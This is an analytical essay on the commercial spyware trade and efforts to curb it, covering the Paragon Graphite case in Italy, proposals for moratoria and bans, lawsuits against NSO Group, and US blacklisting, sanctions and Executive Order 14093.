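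The Italian case is a test of whether a careful vendor and a democratic customer are enough to prevent abuse. Paragon, which calls itself a responsible vendor, forbade customers to use its spyware, Graphite, against journalists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people that they had been targeted with Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who work with a migrant rescue group. Paragon then cut off its Italian customers. In June 2025 the Citizen Lab confirmed Graphite infections on the phones of Fanpage journalist Ciro Pellegrino and a European journalist who remained anonymous.

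The Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that month that the country's services had spied on Casarini and Caccia with legal authorisation, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Legal approval therefore did not keep spyware away from activists, and nobody had publicly established who hacked the journalists. Paragon's willingness to drop a customer is a safeguard, but the company acted on it only after WhatsApp had exposed the attacks. According to the committee, Graphite keeps a log of each use, which the customer cannot delete and Paragon cannot read. Investigators can therefore see the log only if the customer hands it over.

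### A moratorium

David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, thought that people at risk could not wait for such safeguards. In June 2019 he called for an immediate halt to the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until rules protecting human rights were in place (United Nations, *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use*, 2019). Under his proposal, companies would stop selling their tools and servicing those already sold. Governments would stop granting export licences until there was convincing evidence that the tools could be technically restricted to lawful uses, or would be exported only to countries where an independent court had to approve each use.

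Kaye's conditions for lifting the halt are close to what supporters of lawful hacking say they want. He disagreed with them mainly about what should happen until those conditions were met. He saw no reason to trust companies' assurances while evidence of abuse was mounting.

Deibert's essay does not call for a moratorium, although he has backed one elsewhere. Citizen Lab's *The Dangerous Effects of Unregulated Commercial Spyware* (2019) called Kaye's proposed halt to sales and transfers "a necessary and critical move". After journalists reported in July 2021 on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers of possible surveillance targets, Deibert signed the *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* (2021), along with Amnesty International, the International Commission of Jurists and many others. It asked all states to halt the sale, transfer and use of surveillance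 technology immediately. Before lifting the halt, they would have to pass laws with safeguards and remedies for victims, restrict their own purchases to firms that respect human rights, and help develop international standards.

Within months he doubted that this could work. In his *Issues in Science and Technology* article he wrote that a worldwide moratorium would be "little more than a rhetorical plea" as long as even one government supported the industry. Illiberal governments had the most to lose, and democracies were customers too. At the August 2022 hearing, McPhail asked for a moratorium but Deibert did not, and his brief mentioned Kaye's call for one without adopting it. Yet in June 2023, about six months after the essay, he and his colleagues made their first recommendation to Canada's parliamentary committee on national security a moratorium on the sale, export, transfer and use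 of spyware until safeguards were in place.

These positions can be reconciled. Deibert doubted that a global halt would happen, but Canada could stop its own agencies and exporters without waiting for other countries. His doubts probably also explain why he left a global halt out of an essay for foreign policy readers.

### A ban

Amnesty International's *Costa Rica* (2023) calls for a permanent worldwide ban on "highly invasive spyware", which it defines as software whose functions cannot be limited and whose use cannot be independently audited. It also calls for a temporary ban on all other spyware until safeguards exist.

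Amnesty International (2025) puts Pegasus among the spyware that should be permanently banned. Pegasus gives its operator unlimited access by default, so a court cannot confine it to the functions needed for a particular case. Amnesty also argues that Pegasus's use cannot be audited because it is built to escape detection. The argument about access is more convincing, because software can hide from a phone's owner and still keep a record for an inspector, as Graphite's logs suggest. Vendors would therefore have an incentive to add limits and logs and argue that their products fell outside the ban.

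The *Spyware Document Pool* from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, calls on the European Commission to propose a full ban on developing, producing, marketing, selling, exporting or using spyware, whether by states or by private companies. EDRi wants the law to define spyware by what the software does, whatever its maker says it is for. The EU's data protection supervisor also concluded in February 2022 that a complete ban on Pegasus and similar tools was the most effective way to protect fundamental rights. Such a ban would require European governments to give up tools that their own police and intelligence services use.

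### Technology companies and investigators

Deibert also wants technology companies to spend far more on finding spyware and securing their products, to warn victims, and to collect less data about their users. He expects this to require stronger regulation more than a change in business culture. Collecting less data would leave less for an intruder to find, and better security would make attacks more expensive, though it would not end them.

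Deibert wants more organisations to do the kind of forensic work that the Citizen Lab and Amnesty do, and universities and funders to recognise it as a research discipline. That would take many years of public, private and philanthropic funding. The extra forensic work might also settle disputes such as the one over the Catalan report.

### Suing vendors and governments

Spyware victims have few ways to get compensation. Foreign governments can claim sovereign immunity, and vendors can say that their customers did the hacking. Deibert wants laws that let victims sue both, and he suggests that large penalties might make vendors and their investors more cautious.

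WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019 over that year's attack on its users. US courts rejected NSO's claim that it shared its government clients' immunity, and in December 2024 a judge found NSO liable for violating federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, all but $444,719 of it in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

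The reduced award is about 7 per cent of the $61 million that Mexico agreed to pay for Pegasus, so it is unlikely to deter many investors. The injunction is a bigger threat to NSO, which had argued that such an order could put it out of business. But WhatsApp was the plaintiff, so the people whose phones NSO's clients had attacked received no damages from the case.

Apple filed a similar suit in November 2021 and promised to donate any damages to research on surveillance. Deibert's essay counted both lawsuits as signs of progress, but Apple asked the court to dismiss its own in September 2024. It feared that evidence it would have to disclose could help spyware firms get around its defences, and it doubted that it would ever obtain the most important files from NSO.

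The English courts have gone further for an individual victim. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay Ghanem al-Masarir more than £3 million over the Pegasus hacking and the assault in London. Deibert told Canadian parliamentarians that the case showed a possible route from investigation to justice. But the judgment came more than seven years after the Citizen Lab discovered the hack, and it does not guarantee payment, because the law protects much state property from seizure.

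Al-Masarir could sue because British law removes a state's immunity for personal injury caused by acts in the United Kingdom. But in 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American's suit against Ethiopia, which he accused of infecting his computer in Maryland with FinSpy, because part of the alleged wrongdoing had taken place abroad. Suits over remote hacking will usually fail for the same reason, so Deibert's proposal would require the United States to change its immunity law.

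### International rules

For the longer term, Deibert proposes a global control regime and cites as precedents the UN Register of Conventional Arms, the standards for private military contractors, and the ban on landmines. States report their arms imports and exports to the register voluntarily and remain free to trade, whereas the landmine treaty forbids its members to use, make or transfer the weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Deibert's emphasis on transparency and reporting suggests he wants something closer to the register. He concedes that any such regime would need many countries to take part.

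The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024, is the closest thing so far to the rules Deibert proposes. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments endorsed. The code covers several of Deibert's proposals, including export controls, oversight of government use and support for victims. But it is voluntary and lets governments keep buying spyware. Israel, the home of NSO and Candiru, did not endorse it.

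Canada's record shows that a voluntary pledge can have little effect. In spring 2023 it joined a pledge, since backed by nearly two dozen countries, to regulate the industry better. Deibert told parliamentarians in March 2026 that Canada had done very little to carry it out. He asked for export controls and purchasing restrictions aimed at mercenary surveillance firms, visa bans and sanctions on people who help cause abuses, and access to Canadian courts for victims.

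In 2022 Deibert concentrated on how Canadian police bought and used spyware, and proposed a lifetime ban on former security officials working for mercenary spyware firms. By 2026 his main concern was exiles in Canada. He asked Canada to set up a rapid-response hotline, train police in the languages and politics of exile communities, and reverse cuts to refugee support. He also wanted Canada to reconsider the agreement under which it treats the United States as a safe country for refugees.

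His requests on artificial intelligence were broader. He asked Canada to regulate the use of AI, particularly by public agencies, to require independent audits of technology platforms, and to stop cooperating on AI with governments that repress exiles.

Deibert warned against treating the problem as a matter for the intelligence services. Some victims had told the Citizen Lab that Canadian security officers seemed to see them more as possible sources of information than as people who needed help.

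## Did US blacklisting and executive orders curb the trade?

The United States had already tried several of the measures that Deibert asked Canada to adopt in March 2026. Between 2021 and 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports to spyware firms, limited which spyware federal agencies could use, and imposed sanctions and visa bans on people in the industry. These steps made business harder for NSO and perhaps for Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, but the trade continued. Since 2025 the Trump administration has kept the main rules but lifted some sanctions and approved spyware for its immigration agency.

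### The Entity List

In November 2021 the Commerce Department added four companies to the Entity List: NSO and Candiru of Israel, Positive Technologies of Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy of Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, accused the Russian and Singaporean firms of trafficking in tools for breaking into computer systems. According to its *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), NSO and Candiru had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The bureau said that such spyware helped authoritarian governments silence dissidents abroad, and that this threatened the "rules-based international order". Deibert made much the same argument in his essay just over a year later.

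Anyone sending a listed firm goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, including a foreign company reselling American equipment. Exporters to these four firms cannot use the exceptions that often spare them from applying. Officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they will refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

The listing did not forbid NSO to sell Pegasus, freeze its money or stop Americans from investing in it. In *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware*, Capito, Van Grack and Wren (2021) thought the listing could cut NSO off from some computing and software services and make the company less attractive to investors. But they expected it to hurt NSO much less than being listed had hurt Huawei, a Chinese technology company that relied partly on chips made with American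 technology. Spyware firms might find what they needed elsewhere.

The targets were more surprising than the penalty. As Capito and colleagues point out, the bureau seldom lists companies based in allied countries, and both Israeli firms reportedly had ties to Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence. According to The Market Online, an NSO spokesperson said the firm was "dismayed" and would press for a reversal.

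### Executive Order 14093

President Biden's *Executive Order 14093*, issued on 27 March 2023, covers the US government's own use of spyware. It bars a federal agency from using a commercial spyware product in its operations if the agency finds, on credible information, that the product poses either of two kinds of significant risk.

The first kind is a risk to the US government's own security. It may arise if a foreign government or person has used the spyware to break into American officials' devices. It may also arise if the vendor keeps or shares customers' data without permission, discloses American secrets, or answers to a foreign power that spies on the United States.

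The second kind is a risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Evidence of this risk includes the spyware's past use against activists, journalists or politicians to intimidate them or suppress dissent, and its use to track Americans without legal authority. Sales to governments credibly accused of systematic repression in the State Department's human rights reports also count as evidence. An agency must consider the vendor's other products too, so NSO could not avoid the order by renaming Pegasus.

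None of these findings automatically leads to a ban. The agency must also consider whether the vendor knew or should have known about the risk, and whether the vendor has addressed it, for example by cancelling a contract. This gives vendors a reason to drop abusive customers, but it also lets an agency approve a firm with a bad record. Biden was not trying to end the trade, since the order's stated aims include promoting "responsible use of commercial spyware".

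Before an agency uses a product, one of six senior officials must certify that it does not pose significant risks of either kind. The agency's head must then explain the decision to the president's national security adviser and wait up to seven days. Any of the six officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, if there is no feasible alternative. The ban does not cover testing, research or criminal investigations into the spyware trade.

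The executive order has large gaps. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that it does not mention state and local police, does not cover spyware the government makes for itself, and leaves each agency to judge the risks of its own purchases. Its definition of commercial spyware is also narrow, covering only an "end-to-end software suite" that breaks into a device remotely. This excludes tools for extracting data from a phone police have seized, and appears to exclude a single exploit that an agency buys for its own hackers.

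A more serious gap is that the order's test for improper use covers only misuse by foreigners. An agency does not have to consider whether its own agents might misuse the spyware against Americans, which the order leaves to the Constitution and other laws. The order also does not require the public disclosure that Deibert wanted. Agencies report to the national security adviser, and the twice-yearly intelligence assessment of vendors is classified. A later president could revoke the order without Congress's approval.

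### Sanctions and the allied statement

In July 2023 the Commerce Department put Intellexa on the Entity List. According to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, the Treasury sanctioned two people and five entities linked to Intellexa in March 2024, then five more people and one more entity in September. These financial sanctions are harsher than being on the Entity List because they freeze any property within American reach and generally forbid Americans to do business with those named. The administration also imposed visa bans, which can affect executives who have no American assets.

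The United States also led an agreement with other democracies to counter the misuse of commercial spyware. Canada joined it in spring 2023. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls the Biden years a "high-water mark" in American efforts against the industry.

When officials announced the September sanctions, they said Intellexa had continued to sell spyware since the first round in March. Researchers had just found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar.

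### ICE and Paragon

The first public test of the order was a contract signed by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that enforces immigration law and investigates cross-border crime. In September 2024, ICE signed the $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon, the maker of Graphite, for an unspecified product. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract that October to check whether it complied with the order. About three months later, WhatsApp revealed that Graphite had been used to target journalists and activists.

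ICE revived the contract in August 2025. By then the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company it controlled. American ownership might ease the worry that a foreign government controls the vendor, but the order's other test, which concerns misuse, applies to American vendors as well as foreign ones. The evidence of misuse in Italy was stronger in August 2025 than when Biden officials paused the contract.

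The contract was short-lived and closed on 20 January 2026, according to a federal procurement notice. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, later said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. The department would not say whether agents could still use Paragon's tools through a third party, according to KETR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The order covers spyware supplied indirectly, so buying through an intermediary would not avoid it, but it would make the purchase much harder for outsiders to trace.

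By April 2026, ICE was using, or preparing to use, some kind of spyware. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved the purchase and use of a tool against groups that rely on encrypted messaging. The letter does not name the tool (U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 2026). Lyons made the usual case for lawful hacking, citing the deadliness of fentanyl and traffickers' use of encrypted platforms, and promised that any use would comply with the Constitution and involve the agency's lawyers.

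Lyons also wrote that he had certified the tool under Executive Order 14093, but the order did not authorize him to do so. Only six officials can certify a product: the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Of these, only the attorney general can delegate certification, and only to the deputy attorney general. The secretary of homeland security may have certified the tool separately, but Lyons mentioned only his own certification. If his was the only one, ICE approved the spyware without following the order.

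In July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), asked ICE how often it had used Graphite, against whom and under what legal authority. Committee staff had been requesting a briefing since December. Peters fears that agents could use the spyware on protesters, though his letter cites no case of this. His press release states that ICE has confirmed possessing Graphite, but Lyons had confirmed only an unnamed tool.

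A month earlier, Peters had proposed a budget bill amendment that would have banned the department from using such spyware on US citizens. Republicans unanimously voted it down, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Demands ICE Explain Purchase and Use of Powerful Spyware*. The amendment would have filled the order's main gap, its lack of any test for domestic misuse.

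### The Intellexa delistings and the Greek verdict

In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. Merom Harpaz had been a senior executive, Andrea Gambazzi had owned a company that processed payments, and Sara Hamou had provided managerial services and specialised in setting up offshore companies. The Treasury did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment, and it was unclear whether the three still held these roles. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, asked what evidence showed that they had cut their ties.

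On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Hamou, Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian and two other businessmen over the use of Predator in Greece. The offences were unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Record reported that the court imposed sentences totalling more than 126 years, of which the defendants would serve eight under Greek law, but that they remain free while they appeal.

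The verdict is embarrassing for the Treasury, but it does not prove the delisting was wrong. The spying took place in 2020 and 2021. Sanctions are partly meant to make people leave a business, so someone who had since left would have a fair case for removal. Without a public account of the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Hamou had left the business.

### NSO's campaign to get off the list

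NSO has been trying to win over the US government for years. It has spent close to $8 million on lobbying since 2020, according to LAist's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*. In autumn 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, although the status of the deal was still unclear in May 2026. Its new chairman, David Friedman, had been Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel.

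NSO wants American customers as well as relief from export restrictions. The FBI tested Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021, and NSO has since said in a court filing that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency could foreseeably use it. Tech Policy Press reports that Friedman has promised to recruit American police forces as customers. State and local forces would be the easiest to approach, because the executive order does not bind them.

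*Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) reports Friedman's argument that the blacklisting was "political". The decision was a foreign policy choice, and the Commerce Department published its conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. But researchers outside the US government had already documented abuses of Pegasus in several countries, and they have found more since.

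NSO was still on the Entity List in July 2026, according to SpyLedger's *NSO Group*, an unofficial tracker of government restrictions. Executive Order 14093 also still seems to be in force, since Lyons relied on it in April and Peters asked in July for documents showing compliance with it.

New evidence from Poland could make it harder for a federal agency to approve Pegasus. Smalley (2026), in *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*, reported on 2 December that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had accused NSO of having full access to the data the previous government collected with Pegasus. Prosecutors allege that the previous government spied on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. NSO has long maintained that it cannot see its customers' data.

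Tusk's accusation goes further than the prosecutors' findings. They said in October that data had left Poland through servers NSO controlled, so the company was technically able to read it, but they had no evidence that it had done so. Even that ability matters to a government considering buying Pegasus. Under the order, a vendor that keeps or transfers a customer's data without permission may be a security risk, whether or not anyone at the company reads it.

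### What changed in the market

The clearest sign that the Entity List hurt NSO is the company's effort to get off it. NSO's lobbying bill measures that harm only roughly, because the count starts in 2020, before the listing, and the company had been hiring lobbyists and public relations firms since 2018. Its other troubles, such as the WhatsApp lawsuit and Novalpina's loss of control, also began before the listing. The listing probably weakened a company that was already in trouble, but nobody can say by how much.

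Blacklisting did not stop NSO from operating. The Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade with Pegasus in 2026, five years after the listing. Candiru has lasted as long. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) describes how its spyware turned up at Al Jazeera in October 2026. An infection does not show when a customer bought the spyware. But because Apple and other companies keep fixing flaws, successful new attacks suggest that someone is still supplying working exploits.

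Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that use of Predator appeared to slow in 2025, the year after the sanctions, though operators were still using it in Iraq and probably Pakistan. The timing fits the idea that the sanctions worked, but the researchers warned that Intellexa had changed how it named its internet domains, so its servers may have become harder to find.

Figures for the whole market cannot establish whether US measures curbed the trade. The 435 entities that Messieh mapped for the Atlantic Council in 2024 show how widely the industry's companies and investors are spread across borders, and so how easily they could move beyond one government's reach. But the total does not measure sales, customers or attacks, and a single count cannot show whether the trade grew or shrank. Sanctions could even increase the total if a firm set up new companies to avoid them.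 American officials accused Intellexa of using such an "opaque web of corporate entities".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries, roughly half the world's total, had access to spyware and other intrusion tools capable of attacking British devices. This suggests that American measures had not contained the spread. But the estimate does not show how many governments bought their tools after 2021 or how many use them on critics.

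American investors have also returned, although Deibert saw NSO's blacklisting as a warning to them. An American firm bought Paragon while Biden was still in office, and NSO announced its sale to Americans less than four years after it was blacklisted. Buying Paragon was consistent with a policy that tried to steer business towards better-behaved vendors, since Paragon was not blacklisted and had presented itself as the responsible choice. NSO's buyers, by contrast, are betting that the US government will change its position.

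Deibert's essay appeared before Executive Order 14093, which partly matches his earlier proposal that governments buy only from firms with proper human rights checks. His March 2026 testimony suggests that he had since lost confidence in the American government, but he still urged Canada to adopt measures similar to Biden's.
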